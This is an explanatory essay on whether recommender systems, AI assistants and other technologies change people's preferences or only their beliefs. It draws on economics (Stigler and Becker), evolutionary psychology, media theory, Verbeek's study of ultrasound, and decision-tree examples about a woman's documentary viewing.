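# Do technologies and AI systems shape human preferences or only transmit them?

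## Beliefs, preferences and what it means to shape them

People often want different things after they start using a new technology. One explanation is that the technology only gave them information, so they still pursue the same ends but with better or worse knowledge of how to reach them. The other is that using the technology changed the ends. This disagreement is older than computers, and it now extends to software that picks what people watch and answers their questions.

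A woman who had never watched documentaries might, after a year with a streaming service, watch one every week. Her viewing record would look the same under each of three explanations. She may have learned that the service has hundreds of documentaries, or that they are better than the ones she remembers from school, in which case her beliefs changed. The service may have put them at the top of her screen each evening, and she would have watched them years ago if anyone had done that. This would be an effect of salience, meaning how likely she is to notice an option, whatever its merits. Or she may have come to like documentaries, and now looks forward to an evening that would once have bored her. Her preferences changed only in this last case.

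A recommender system chooses and orders the items a user sees. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes how Netflix uses one algorithm to select and order the rows of its homepage and others to order the titles within each row. Netflix's American catalogue holds about 7,000 titles, but the vast majority of viewing that starts from a recommendation comes from the first ten titles of the first ten rows.

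In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), most of them Netflix employees, fitted a model of choice to the viewing of two million users. Recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that he watches it. But when they compared a user who gets a recommendation because the system expects him to like the title with an average user who gets none, exposure alone accounted for only 6.8% of the difference in viewing. Another 51.3% came from the first user's existing inclination to watch the title, and 41.9% from recommendations having a stronger effect on the users the system selects. Placement alone therefore seems a real but rather weak explanation for the woman's weekly documentary. However, the figures don't show where the inclination came from. The model estimates each user's current taste from what he has already watched, so if last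 year's recommendations gave the woman her taste for documentaries, the model would count that taste as existing inclination this year.

### The terms

A belief is about how things are, for example that the service carries documentaries or that a particular one is two hours long. A preference is a person's ranking of outcomes by how much she wants them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) characterises preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, meaning that they belong to someone, concern value rather than fact, and compare one thing with another. In this sense, someone who likes documentaries has a preference only if she likes them more than something else, such as thrillers.

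That definition concerns preferences over outcomes, but people also rank actions and products, and new information alone can reverse those rankings. Someone who buys fluoride toothpaste because she believes it prevents cavities may switch brands when she stops believing it, even though she wants healthy teeth as much as before. The encyclopedia calls this doxastic (belief-driven) preference change and contrasts it with valuational change, as when someone tires of one brand of mustard and starts to like another better. Everyone in the debate accepts that information changes which products people buy, but they disagree about whether technologies and AI systems also cause valuational change.

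A value is a broad and fairly lasting preference, such as for security or achievement, that guides choices in many situations. Schwartz (2022), the psychologist behind the most widely used theory of values, describes them as desirable goals that motivate action and that reach across particular actions and situations. An attitude is narrower. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, reports the definition of an earlier psychologist, Milton Rokeach: an attitude is an organised cluster of beliefs about one object or situation, some of them factual and some evaluative. This makes attitude scores awkward evidence. If the woman now rates documentaries 7 out of 10 where she once gave them 3, she may have found out that they are better made than she thought, or she may have begun to care about the things they teach, and the score can't tell these apart. (Both Rokeach and Schwartz also define values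 as a kind of belief. That usage would blur the question at issue, which needs a word for matters of fact alone.)

A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have. The standard example is an addict who would prefer not to want to smoke. The woman may have wished for years that she enjoyed documentaries, or she may be sorry that novels no longer hold her attention. Her meta-preferences help determine whether a change in her tastes was welcome, but they give little evidence of whether it happened.

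All of this treats preferences as states of mind that lie behind choices. A rival tradition in economics, which goes back to a 1938 proposal by Paul Samuelson, defines preferences by choices. On that definition, the woman's preferences changed when her viewing did, and there is nothing left to investigate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two objections to it. First, complex choices, such as what to study, depend on what people believe will follow from them as well as on what they want. Second, people have preferences among things they cannot choose between, such as which prize to win in a lottery.

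### Means and ends in a decision tree

Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, formally distinguish knowing from wanting using dynamic programming, a standard way of modelling decisions in engineering and computer science. It represents a person as working through a tree of possible actions and their results. In this tree, the transition function gives the probability that an action leads to an outcome. The reward function gives each outcome a number, which is positive if the person finds it desirable, negative if undesirable, and zero if she is indifferent.

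In their example, a child in a kitchen can open the fridge, which leads to a chocolate bar with probability 0.9. The kitchen itself is worth 0 and the chocolate is worth 10, so opening the fridge is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the child hears that someone has probably eaten the chocolate, the 0.9 might drop to 0.1 and the worth of opening the fridge to 1, although she likes chocolate as much as before. If she gets sick of chocolate, the 10 drops instead, although she still knows where to find it. The transition function, which contains the probabilities, represents what she knows about how to get things, and the reward function, which contains the values, represents what she wants.

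We can do the same for the woman and her documentaries, using invented numbers. Suppose a thriller turns out well with probability 0.8, a good thriller is worth 5 to her, and any film that turns out badly is worth 0. Playing a thriller is then worth 4 to her on average.

| | Chance that a documentary turns out well | Worth of a good documentary | Worth of playing a documentary | Worth of playing a thriller |
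|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the subscription | 0.4 | 6 | 2.4 | 4 |
| After a year, if she learned that they are good | 0.9 | 6 | 5.4 | 4 |
| After a year, if she came to like them more | 0.4 | 12 | 4.8 | 4 |

She switches to documentaries either way. Salience has no column because it concerns which branches of the tree she considers at all. A woman who already has the numbers in the middle row, but never thinks of documentaries at nine in the evening, will keep playing thrillers until something brings a documentary to her attention.

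Sorting a real case into these rows is hard because the same object can be an end for one person and a means for another. Rigoli and Lennon discuss someone who copies the haircut of a prestigious person. He may have come to like the haircut itself, which would add a new entry to his reward function. Or he may wear it to be liked, which would make it a new means to an end he already had. They say nobody yet knows when such copying creates new ends. A habit of watching documentaries is ambiguous in the same way if it started because everyone at work was discussing the same series.

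People's inability to explain what they do also doesn't show that they have a new end. In a laboratory study that Rigoli and Lennon discuss, successive groups of participants got better at a technical task but continued to understand little about why the techniques worked. They may well have aimed to score highly throughout. They learned which techniques scored, which is knowledge of means even without an understanding of the causes.

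### The two accounts and the ground between them

The transmission account holds that culture and technology affect people only by giving them information, and don't change their basic ends. Its strongest form allows no exceptions. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, combined with changes in information, prices and income, can explain even addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing. Some theorists of cultural evolution similarly assume that all ends are ultimately innate, so that an archer values accurate aim only because it brings in game. On this view, the woman with the documentaries still wants what she wanted before (rest, company, something to talk about) and has learned that documentaries provide it.

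This view is attractive because it disciplines theorists. "Her tastes changed" can explain any behaviour, so it explains very little. A theorist who rules it out has to look for a missing fact that explains the behaviour, and there often is one. Much existing theory also builds in this view. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues observe in *Preference Change* that most models of rational action let preferences change only when beliefs do.

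On the shaping account, using tools, media or AI systems changes people's ends or the mental processes that form them. Kanwal and Tran (2026) give one of the strongest versions of this account in *Constructive Alignment*. In their view, people form their preference rankings while acting, rather than starting with a complete ranking and needing only information about how to satisfy it. The tools people use influence these rankings by making some actions easy and some features of a situation hard to miss. If they are right, the transmission account is mistaken in assuming that people already have settled ends for the information to serve.

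Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers (short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity and values) and argue that interaction reshapes all of them. The transmission account also predicts changes in instrumental goals, since these are means. The claim that technology changes values needs evidence about values, but some of the evidence they cite concerns something else. For example, one experiment on 689,003 Facebook users found that altering what people saw in their feeds shifted the emotion they expressed in their posts. It didn't measure how they ranked outcomes.

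Several positions lie between these two. Rigoli and Lennon hold that some ends, such as food, water and certain social and cognitive motives, are innate and the same in every culture, while people acquire other ends through experience and imitation. On this view, a streaming service could give someone a taste for documentaries but could not remove her desire for water.

Another intermediate position starts from gaps in people's preferences. Cadilhac and colleagues argue that preferences can change when a person becomes aware of unforeseen possibilities. Before the subscription, the woman may never have ranked four-hour films about glaciers against anything. Whether the service shaped her depends on the kind of gap it filled. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes gaps that can close in only one way, because there was a ranking to discover, from gaps that could close in several. If she would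 have come to like glacier films after any reasonable introduction to them, the service uncovered a preference. If a year of stand-up comedy would have made her just as devoted to comedy, the service helped to create her preference. Her viewing history is the same in both cases. This is probably common with new media, which by definition offer things that people have not yet compared.

### Shaping, intention and manipulation

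The accounts exclude each other only in their strongest forms. A single system can inform people and change their ends, even in the same act. Kanwal and Tran build this into a formal model in which a person's beliefs $b_t$ and preferences $\theta_t$ at time $t$ are separate quantities that evolve together with the state of the world $x_t$. With $z_t$ as shorthand for all three, the model gives each possible next step a probability:

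$$P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t, m_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is what the system does and $m_t$ is the design of the interaction, for example how the options are framed. In the formula, tomorrow's world, preferences and beliefs depend, with some randomness, on today's and on $a_t$ and $m_t$. Suppose the service plays the woman a film about pig farming. She learns how farmers keep pigs, and she may also start to care what happens to pigs.

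An AI assistant, a conversational system that runs on a large language model, has at least as much scope as a recommender to shape both beliefs and preferences. A recommender picks among existing items, whereas an assistant writes its answer for the person who asked. People also go to assistants for facts, advice and drafts of their own letters. Researchers have often measured the effect on belief. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), for instance, measures whether users abandon their initial stance after reading an AI's answer and how far their conviction moves towards or away from that answer. Even large changes on these measures would not show whether users' preferences had changed.

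A system can shape people's preferences without anyone intending it to. The Netflix recommender optimises for signals such as plays and thumbs ratings, which serve as proxies for whether members will stay with the service. It isn't designed to make members like particular genres, but a member could still develop a taste for documentaries because it showed her more of whatever she finished. The page layout might contribute too, although its designers chose it for other reasons.

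Shaping preferences is also different from manipulation. Kanwal and Tran regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself, and treat manipulation as something to limit separately. This seems right. Parents and schools try to shape what children care about, mostly in the open and with general approval. A swindler, by contrast, can manipulate a man without changing his ends, by giving him a false transition function. The victim still wants money, but now believes that handing over his savings will bring him more of it. Whether shaping someone's preferences wrongs them depends on how it came about and on whether they endorse the result in light of their meta-preferences.

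### Three questions for any study

A study that reports a change in what people want after using a technology faces three questions:

- Does the change last after people stop using the system?
- Does it carry over to choices they make without the system?
- Does it remain when people have the same information?

If the woman cancels her subscription and is back to thrillers within a week, placement probably explains most of the change in what she chose. Some changes in values also last much longer than others. Steinert reports that priming, which activates an idea without the person noticing, makes a value more important only momentarily. In one experiment, self-persuasion exercises led people to give more importance to the welfare of those close to them for up to a month. Moving from Poland to Britain produced longer-lasting changes. A temporary change may still be a change in preference,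 but it matters less for how someone lives.

Whether the change carries over to other settings is a stricter test of salience than whether it lasts. If she picks a documentary from a library shelf, the service's homepage cannot have put it in front of her. But neither test rules out a change in belief, because she will remember what she has learned at the library and after cancelling the service.

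This is why we need to ask about information, and that question is the hardest to answer well. In the decision tree, suppose that a neighbour who never subscribed shares the woman's original tastes, and that both learn that nine documentaries in ten turn out well. Playing one is then worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 to the neighbour and, if the woman's tastes did change, 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 to her. If the alternative is the usual thriller, worth 4, both choose the documentary, and a researcher who stopped there would find no difference between them. But if the alternative is a thriller that would be worth 8 to either of them if it turned out well, so that playing it is worth 6.4, the neighbour chooses the thriller and the woman still chooses the documentary. The researcher therefore has to offer options close enough in value for a difference in ends to change the choice.

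Giving people the same information can also hide a change in preferences. If the film about pig farming made the woman care about pigs, showing it to the neighbour to give him the same facts may make him care about pigs too. The two would then choose alike, and it would look as though the service had only passed on information.

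## Theories in which culture and technology only supply information

Three theories come close to the transmission account, and they are easy to confuse because all three are about information. Stigler and Becker assume that people's tastes are fixed. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides assume that people process what others tell and show them with fixed mental mechanisms. A more recent group of social scientists, psychologists and statisticians treats large AI models as a new way of passing on what people have already produced, and doesn't assume that anything about the users is fixed. Only Stigler and Becker claim that people's basic ends stay the same.

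### Constant tastes and growing skill

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) treated tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone, like the Rocky Mountains. In their view, economists should therefore explain a change in behaviour by looking for a change in prices or incomes, however long that takes.

Stigler and Becker make this account workable even for how people take to opera or heroin, where it seems implausible, by changing what tastes are about. In their model, a household combines market goods with time and skill to produce what it ultimately wants, such as music appreciation, euphoria or social distinction. Nobody sells music appreciation, but it has a "shadow price", which is the time and money the household must spend to produce one more unit.

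Their main example starts from an observation by the economist Alfred Marshall that people who hear a lot of good music usually come to want more of it. Marshall took this for a change in taste. Stigler and Becker instead write

$$U = U(M, Z), \qquad M = M(t, S)$$

where $M$ is the music appreciation a person enjoys, $Z$ is everything else he enjoys, $t$ is the time he gives to music and $S$ is his "music capital", meaning his training and skill. Past listening and education both add to $S$, and a higher $S$ makes each hour of listening yield more appreciation. The function $U$, which represents his tastes, never changes.

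A hypothetical example shows how devotion to music can grow under these assumptions. A man has four free hours every evening. An hour spent on anything other than music always gives him one unit of $Z$, and his tastes stay fixed at $U = \sqrt{M} + \sqrt{Z}$.

| | Appreciation from an hour of music | Hours of music he chooses | Appreciation he enjoys | Time cost of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
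| Before practice | 1 | 2 | 2 | 60 minutes |
| After practice | 3 | 3 | 9 | 20 minutes |

As a beginner he does best by splitting the evening equally. Once he is practised, two hours of music would give him $\sqrt{6} + \sqrt{2} \approx 3.9$, but three hours give him $\sqrt{9} + \sqrt{1} = 4$, so he listens for longer. On Stigler and Becker's account, he does so because each hour now gives him more appreciation, and his tastes have not changed. Someone who only timed him would say that he had grown fonder of music.

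In the full model, people also look ahead. The shadow price of appreciation at age $j$ is

$$\pi_j = \frac{w}{MP_j} - A_j$$

where $w$ is the wage (what an hour of his time is worth), $MP_j$ is the appreciation he gets from one more hour, and $A_j$ is the value of the time that today's listening will save him later by making him more skilled. A young listener has many years in which to use the skill, so he has an extra reason to listen now. $A_j$ falls towards zero near the end of life, and Stigler and Becker infer that attachment to music may be stronger among the young. The model doesn't always predict more hours of listening, however. A man who wants only so much music can use his skill to get it in less time.

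For heroin, they assume the opposite effect. Each use reduces the stock of "euphoric capital", so it takes more heroin to produce the same euphoria, and a user who is unwilling to accept much less euphoria takes more. They explain advertising as a source of information. An advertisement for jewellery makes a household believe, rightly or wrongly, that a necklace yields more prestige per dollar than it had thought. The household buys the necklace, perhaps in place of a fur coat, but cares about prestige exactly as much as before.

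The same treatment applies to the woman with the documentaries. When the worth of a good documentary rose from 6 to 12 for her, that counted earlier as a change in her preferences. Stigler and Becker could accept both numbers and say that a good documentary now gives her two units of appreciation instead of one, with each unit still worth 6. Whether her preferences changed then depends on whether the outcome she ranks is "a good documentary" or "appreciation". Researchers can observe her watching a documentary, but they have to infer how much appreciation she gets from it.

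### Whether any observation could refute fixed tastes

Stigler and Becker acknowledge that no single observation is likely to refute their thesis. They call it trivial in one respect, since it amounts only to a recommendation that economists apply standard economic logic as widely as they can. They list facts it can't yet explain, such as why so few modern societies are polygynous, and treat explaining them as work still to do. They concede that behaviour that stays the same while prices and incomes change might contradict the thesis. But they explain habits by the cost of searching for information and learning new skills, which would account for many such cases.

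Their particular models are easier to test. They imply that a price rise should have a relatively small effect on consumption among people attached to a harmfully addictive good, and a relatively large one among people attached to a beneficially addictive good like music. If concert tickets doubled in price and devoted listeners went just as often, that would count against the music model. An economist could still revise the model by adding another kind of capital, and keep the assumption that tastes are fixed.

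*Demand* (2011), a handbook chapter on the economics of the arts, reports Italian survey data that fit the skill explanation. People who take part in musical activities listen to all kinds of music, whereas non-musicians listen selectively to popular music. But people with broad tastes may also be more likely to take up an instrument. A better test would give music lessons to a random half of the participants and measure skill separately from liking. Suppose some participants became equally good at following a fugue, spending the same time and money, but only half of that group wanted to hear more fugues. Stigler and Becker would then need an unmeasured difference in capital to explain why. Because they could always propose one, their general thesis cannot be refuted.

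Their best defence is that assuming fixed tastes disciplines theorists. They call unstable tastes "a convenient crutch" for economists whose analysis has bogged down. This is a good reason to look first for a change in prices, skill or knowledge, but a poor reason to conclude that tastes stayed the same if the search finds nothing. Theorists can also give up fixed tastes and still use formal models. Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, sets out three. In the first, only a person's information changes. In the second, his prior beliefs can change too, and in the third, so can his fundamental desires. The third can explain everything the other two can, so the choice between them has to rest on evidence and simplicity.

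Cadilhac and colleagues' objection about unforeseen possibilities applies here too. Stigler and Becker can plausibly reply that new goods are mostly new inputs to old ends. A person who had never heard of a smartphone could already want company and distraction. The reply works less well for someone who takes up chess problems or free jazz, because it is hard to name an older end that these activities serve without inventing one to fit the theory.

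### Evolved mechanisms that take culture as input

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) argued against the view, which they said social scientists had held for a century, that the mind is a general-purpose learner that each society fills with its own content. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) repeated the objection that this view leaves out circuits that natural selection specialised to respond to particular kinds of input.

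In their alternative, the Integrated Causal Model, natural selection built many specialised mechanisms for tasks such as choosing mates, learning a language, dealing with relatives and cooperating. These mechanisms generate some of the content of culture. Other people's mechanisms then adopt or modify that content, and the process repeats across a population under its particular ecological and economic conditions. Nettle and Heintz, in *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective*, describe this as one person's output becoming another's input. They argue that languages become easier to learn and tunes easier to sing over many repetitions, because each person who passes them on changes them a little in that direction.

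None of this requires people's wants to be the same everywhere. Tooby and Cosmides have a category, evoked culture, for differences that arise when the same mechanisms meet different local conditions. Suppose that every child has a mechanism for finding out what earns respect. In a village that admires singers, she notices this and wants to sing, and in a village that admires hunters, she wants to hunt. She might treat singing as a means to respect, or she might come to want it for itself. The Integrated Causal Model allows both. It holds the machinery constant, and how much this constrains people's ends depends on what the machinery does. Nettle and Heintz accept that in some areas of culture it may constrain very little. (Cecilia Heyes, whose theory of "cognitive gadgets" comes up in the next section, denies that even the machinery is all innate.)

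Some psychologists raise a more basic objection, that describing mind and culture in terms of information leaves something out. Both sides agree that mind and culture evolved together. Once early humans used words and stone tools, natural selection favoured those who used them better. On the informational view, a hand axe and the stone it came from carry information about angles and edges, and selection produced mechanisms for processing it. On these psychologists' semiotic view, a stone carries no information until someone takes it to mean something. Some ancient hand axes show no wear, and others are too big to be practical, so they may have signified strength or standing to the people who saw them. Selection would then have favoured a general ability to give things meaning. Cousins (2012), in *A semiotic approach to mind and culture*, argues that the information-processing model fails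 to account for how people "point to" things from a first-person perspective.

If people interpret things according to goals they hold in memory, their goals can change much faster than evolved circuits could. But when something takes on a new meaning for people, often only their means of reaching a goal have changed. Around 13,000 years ago, gatherers in the Fertile Crescent ran short of wild cereals and began to sow the seeds. The seeds had come to mean something new to them, but their goal was still to get grain.

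Nettle and Heintz treat cultural meanings as mental representations that members of a community share, together with the words and objects that express them. This is their reply to the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who placed meaning in public symbols and denied that it exists in anyone's head. On their view, an anthropologist who explains what a ritual means is attributing mental states to the participants, and psychologists can study the causes of those states like any others. This also seems to answer the charge that the informational view ignores meaning. But the states that Nettle and Heintz list include desires and intentions as well as beliefs, which makes it harder to use the informational view to argue that people's ends are fixed.

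### What "information" covers

The usual definition of culture is just as broad. The evolutionary theorists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson define it as information that affects people's behaviour and that they acquire from others by teaching, imitation or other social means. Alex Mesoudi and others in the field use similar definitions. Richerson and Boyd use "information" more broadly than everyday English, where it suggests facts and instructions. In the sentence after their definition, quoted in Sperber and Claidière's *Defining and explaining culture* (2008), they explain that they mean "any kind of mental state, conscious or not" that people acquire or modify by social learning and that affects behaviour.

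A want is a mental state, so a want learned from other people is information in Boyd and Richerson's sense. The woman's enthusiasm for documentaries qualifies if she caught it from a colleague, and so does the sense of duty that a child learns from her parents. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that culture leaves people's ends alone because culture is information and information only tells people how to get what they want. That argument uses "information" in Boyd and Richerson's sense in its first premise and in the everyday sense in its second.

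Nettle and Heintz find the definition both too broad and too narrow. It would count a belief about where the cheese is in the fridge as cultural if one partner learned it from the other. Yet it would exclude the way people in Japan sit closer to the ground than Europeans because their chairs are lower, since they did not learn this from other sitters or from the makers of the chairs. The second objection matters for technology because a chair or a homepage can change what people do by making one action easier, without teaching them anything or altering what they want. Stigler and Becker would call that a change in price.

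Sperber and Claidière's main objection is that people rarely copy the cultural information they receive and instead rebuild it from incomplete evidence, using knowledge and habits they already have. For example, cooks who adopt a foreign stew change the proportions a little each time, mostly without noticing, and the recipe becomes more like the local cuisine. People who hear a foreign word remember it with the sounds of their own language.

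Sperber and Claidière argue that culture can stay stable even if everyone rebuilds what they receive, because people tend to rebuild it in the same direction. Children in one community hear quite different sentences but end up with very similar grammars because their minds are similar. Boyd and Richerson can fairly respond that a model has to simplify, and that treating transmission mainly as a choice among variants has taught researchers a lot. Sperber and Claidière grant this but object that the simplification leaves out much of what keeps culture stable.

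Reconstruction makes it less likely that a film or a chatbot simply installs a new desire in people, since what they already like affects what they take from it, as the cooks' palates affected the stew. But local cuisine did much to shape those palates, so culture can still influence people's ends. Reconstruction also means that researchers can't infer a medium's effect on people from its content. The film about pig farming might leave one viewer caring about pigs and another knowing more about the price of feed.

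### Large AI models as a cultural technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models have more in common with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies than with intelligent agents. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, explains the term "cultural technology" in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*. People pass on all technologies, but a cultural technology changes how they pass things on, as printing and sound recording did. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on letters by thousands of earlier applicants and on the work of the people who rated the model's outputs during training.

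Farrell and colleagues write that people create beliefs and values, and that cultural and social technologies transmit and organise both. A technology that carries values from some people to others can change the recipients' values, even if it creates none of its own. Their view therefore differs from the transmission account, although it might look like that account applied to AI.

Farrell and colleagues also expect the effects to be large. They think eighteenth-century advances in printing played an important role in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution by letting new ideas spread quickly. They don't claim to know whether AI will matter as much, but they think that seeing it as a cultural technology should raise people's estimate of its impact. They worry about homogenisation, among other things, because models are most accurate in the situations most common in their training data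 and so may draw people towards what is already typical. The same models could instead bring together perspectives that are rarely combined. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi add that markets, bureaucracies and even democracies have displaced older and more intimate forms of social life. They also point out that developers update large language models only at long intervals because training costs so much, whereas the models that match users with posts and advertisements are cheap enough to change quickly and can therefore respond sooner to what users do.

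Some of the claims Farrell and colleagues use to support their view are now out of date. In early 2025 they described large models as systems that simply sample and generate text, but AI agents now do more than that. It also seems odd to call a model a channel between people if it works out something that nobody ever wrote down. Brinkmann and colleagues, who write of "machine culture", give machines a larger part in producing culture. The best defence of Farrell and colleagues' view is that models can be like markets without merely copying information. A market price sums up facts about supply and demand that no single trader knows, and Farrell and colleagues say from the start that models reorganise and transform what people have made.

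The outcome of this argument matters less for human preferences than one might expect. A printing press has no goals, but pamphlets may still have changed what their readers wanted. Shalizi, crediting Sperber, describes culture as alternating between public forms, such as text, and what people make of them in their heads. A job application drafted by a chatbot is one of those public forms. If the draft describes the applicant as eager for responsibility, he may learn that employers like to read this, or he may begin to want responsibility. The view of AI as a cultural technology is compatible with both effects.

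## Theories in which tools and media change what people value

Theorists who think technologies do more than inform people disagree about whether technologies change what people notice, how they think, or what they want. A few apply the idea to whole cultures. Only the claim about wants is directly about preferences. The others need a further argument to show that preferences change, because someone can notice different things or reason differently and still want the same things.

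### What people notice

In *Understanding Media* (1964), the literary scholar Marshall McLuhan argued that the real "message" of a medium is the change of scale, pace or pattern it brings into human affairs, and that people mistakenly look for its effects in its content. The railway led to new kinds of cities, work and leisure, whatever freight the trains carried. Electric light changed how people live together, whether they used it for brain surgery or for baseball at night.

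The shaping account rejects the idea that a technology can only, in McLuhan's words, "add itself on to what we already are". McLuhan attributed this idea to General David Sarnoff and mocked him for saying that the products of science are neither good nor bad in themselves and that everything depends on how people use them. McLuhan answered that one could say the same of the smallpox virus.

His examples don't establish it, however. Railways made distant places cheap to reach, but a clerk who moved to a suburb when the trains came may have wanted a garden all along. Stigler and Becker would attribute his move to the fall in price. McLuhan's more distinctive claim is that technologies work below the level of opinion. In a much-quoted passage of *Understanding Media*, he writes that they alter "sense ratios or patterns of perception" steadily and without resistance. That would explain why an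 opinion poll might miss the effect, but researchers would still need a way to measure sense ratios.

Philosophers of "technological mediation" study perception case by case. One of them, Don Ihde, examined instruments that produce an image or a reading for people to interpret. He called the relation between people and such instruments hermeneutic. For example, astronomers can't see radio waves, so they can't check a radio telescope's image against a direct view. The best-known application of this idea, *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (Verbeek, 2008), argues that pregnancy scans change the moral position of parents.

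The Dutch health system, as he describes it, offered two routine scans. In the first, between the 10th and 12th weeks, the practitioner estimated the fetus's age and measured the thickness of its nape, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome. In the second, at 20 weeks, the practitioner checked the whole body for defects. Dutch law allowed abortion, under certain conditions, until the 24th week.

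An 11-week fetus is about 8.5 centimetres long and weighs 30 grams, but on an ultrasound screen it appears as large as a newborn baby. It also appears separate from its mother's body. Parents may learn its sex and start to call it by name. Verbeek concludes that the image leads people to treat the fetus as a person. The scanner's software presents the fetus as a set of measurements and risks, so they also treat it as a patient.

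Once parents can look for a defect, they have to choose whether to look, and declining is a deliberate choice in a society that expects them to have the scan. If the risk of Down's syndrome seems high, only amniocentesis (a test of the fluid around the fetus) can confirm or rule it out, and Verbeek puts the chance that the test causes a miscarriage at about 1 in 250. If the result is positive, the parents must decide whether to continue the pregnancy. In Verbeek's words, "expecting a child" has become "choosing a child". It is also hard to have the scan without looking for defects, since a couple who want only a due date may still find themselves studying the practitioner's face for signs of a problem.

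The parents' roles also change, as both now make decisions about the life of their unborn child. The mother loses her privileged knowledge of the child to professionals, who may begin to see her as an environment with hazards to monitor. The father often feels more involved, partly because employers give him time off more readily for a scan than for a visit to the midwife.

Most of this is compatible with the transmission account, because the scan gives parents information and a new option. Verbeek's best evidence for something more is that many parents accept amniocentesis even though, in many cases, a miscarriage is likelier than Down's syndrome. Suppose that the scan puts a couple's risk of Down's syndrome at 1 in 1,000 and that they would end the pregnancy after a positive result. In 1,000 such pregnancies, the test would find one case and cause four miscarriages, nearly all of healthy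 fetuses. If the couple understand the odds and want the test only for this purpose, avoiding the one outcome must matter more than four times as much to them as avoiding the other. (They may also value certainty for its own sake.)

The calculation shows how couples rank the two outcomes, but not how they came to rank them that way. Many couples have probably never compared these outcomes before a clinic offers them the test. In that case, the scan would have led them to form a preference where they had none, as in the gap-filling case from the discussion of unforeseen possibilities.

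Parents' attachment to the fetus is a better candidate for an end that technology changes. Verbeek says that seeing the fetus can strengthen this bond and so discourage abortion, even as the diagnosis of defects encourages it. *Seeing, Feeling, Doing* examines laws that require a woman to have a scan, and staff to show her the images, before an abortion. The lawmakers behind them presume that seeing a fetus strengthens a woman's bond with it and changes how she acts towards it. To test this, researchers could give two groups of women the same medical facts and show the images to only one. Those facts could not explain a difference between the groups.

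The Australian midwives in *A routine tool with far-reaching influence* also connected scans with seeing the fetus as a person, and they asked whether scans reduce society's tolerance for disability. Midwives see many parents, so their professional opinion is some evidence, but it doesn't measure what the parents want.

### How people think

In *The Instrumental Method in Psychology*, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky (1930) described tools that people use on their own minds, such as language, counting systems, maps, diagrams and a knot in a handkerchief. In ordinary memory, he said, one thing reminds a person directly of another, which he wrote as $A \to B$. Someone who ties a knot $X$ replaces this link with two others, $A \to X$ and $X \to B$. Each is a natural association, and the result is the same, but the person has arranged it deliberately. Adding such a tool brings new mental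 functions into play, makes some old ones unnecessary, and changes the order and intensity of the rest.

A man who ties a knot as a reminder still wants to do the same thing. Vygotsky's tools could affect what he wants only indirectly, by giving him more control over himself. For example, a smoker who wishes he wanted fewer cigarettes might keep a count of them and, after some months, want fewer.

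Lambros Malafouris, an archaeologist, goes further in *How Things Shape the Mind* (2013). In his theory of material engagement, handling materials is part of thinking. His standard example is a potter at the wheel, whose intention takes shape as the clay moves rather than being a finished plan that her hands carry out. If this is right, people form some of their goals while making things, much as Kanwal and Tran say they form rankings while acting. But the potter presumably sat down wanting to make a good pot, and a defender of the transmission account could say that everything after that was her working out how to make one.

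Tooby and Cosmides accept that culture gives the mind material to work on. Heyes (2019), in *Cognitive gadgets*, argues that culture also builds much of the mental machinery that processes it. Her main example is imitation. Two psychologists reported in the late 1970s that newborn babies copy facial expressions, which suggested that humans inherit the ability. But researchers at the University of Queensland later tested 106 babies on nine gestures at four ages and found that the babies copied only one, sticking out the tongue. Heyes thinks this may be a reflex response to excitement.

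Heyes argues that children learn to imitate by seeing a movement while they feel themselves make it. They get this experience from mirrors and from adults who copy them. In a 2018 study, babies whose mothers imitated their facial movements more were better at imitating facial movements but no better at imitating hand movements. An inherited talent for imitation would not easily explain such a narrow effect. Heyes also argues that children learn to attribute beliefs and desires to others through conversation. The more often mothers mentioned desires and emotions to their 15-month-olds, the better the children were at using words for mental states and recognising emotions at 24 months. This evidence is weaker because mothers who talk more about feelings may also pass on genes for verbal ability.

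According to Heyes, babies inherit a "genetic starter kit", which includes an interest in faces and voices and the ability to learn associations. Her theory suggests how a technology could influence goals without conveying any message about them, though it does not imply that new machinery brings new goals. People who pick up wants from others must first work out what the others want. If children learn that skill from adults, then anything that changes how adults and children spend time together could affect it.

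### What people want

Rigoli and Lennon's theory of cultural incentive learning is about ends themselves. They start from psychological experiments in which something neutral became desirable.

In one of these, researchers repeatedly showed rats a visual cue just before giving them sugar water. They then gave the rats the sugar water together with lithium chloride, which made them sick and put them off it. Last, they gave the rats a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water, and the rats pressed it repeatedly. In the notation of the decision tree, the worth of the cue to a rat is

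$$V_{\text{cue}} = r + p \times V_{\text{sugar}}$$

where $r$ is what the cue is worth in itself, $p$ is the probability that sugar water follows, and $V_{\text{sugar}}$ is the worth of the sugar water. After the lithium chloride, $V_{\text{sugar}}$ is zero or negative. A rat that still works for the cue must have a positive $r$, so the cue has become an end. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that it evolved because valuing a reliable sign takes less mental effort than tracking everything the sign leads to. The drawback is that the value can outlive the connection.

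In people, conditioned reinforcement can also occur without first-hand experience. Children who had only watched others receive a cue and then a reward were later more willing than a control group to work for the cue. Rigoli and Lennon think tales and rumours can have the same effect.

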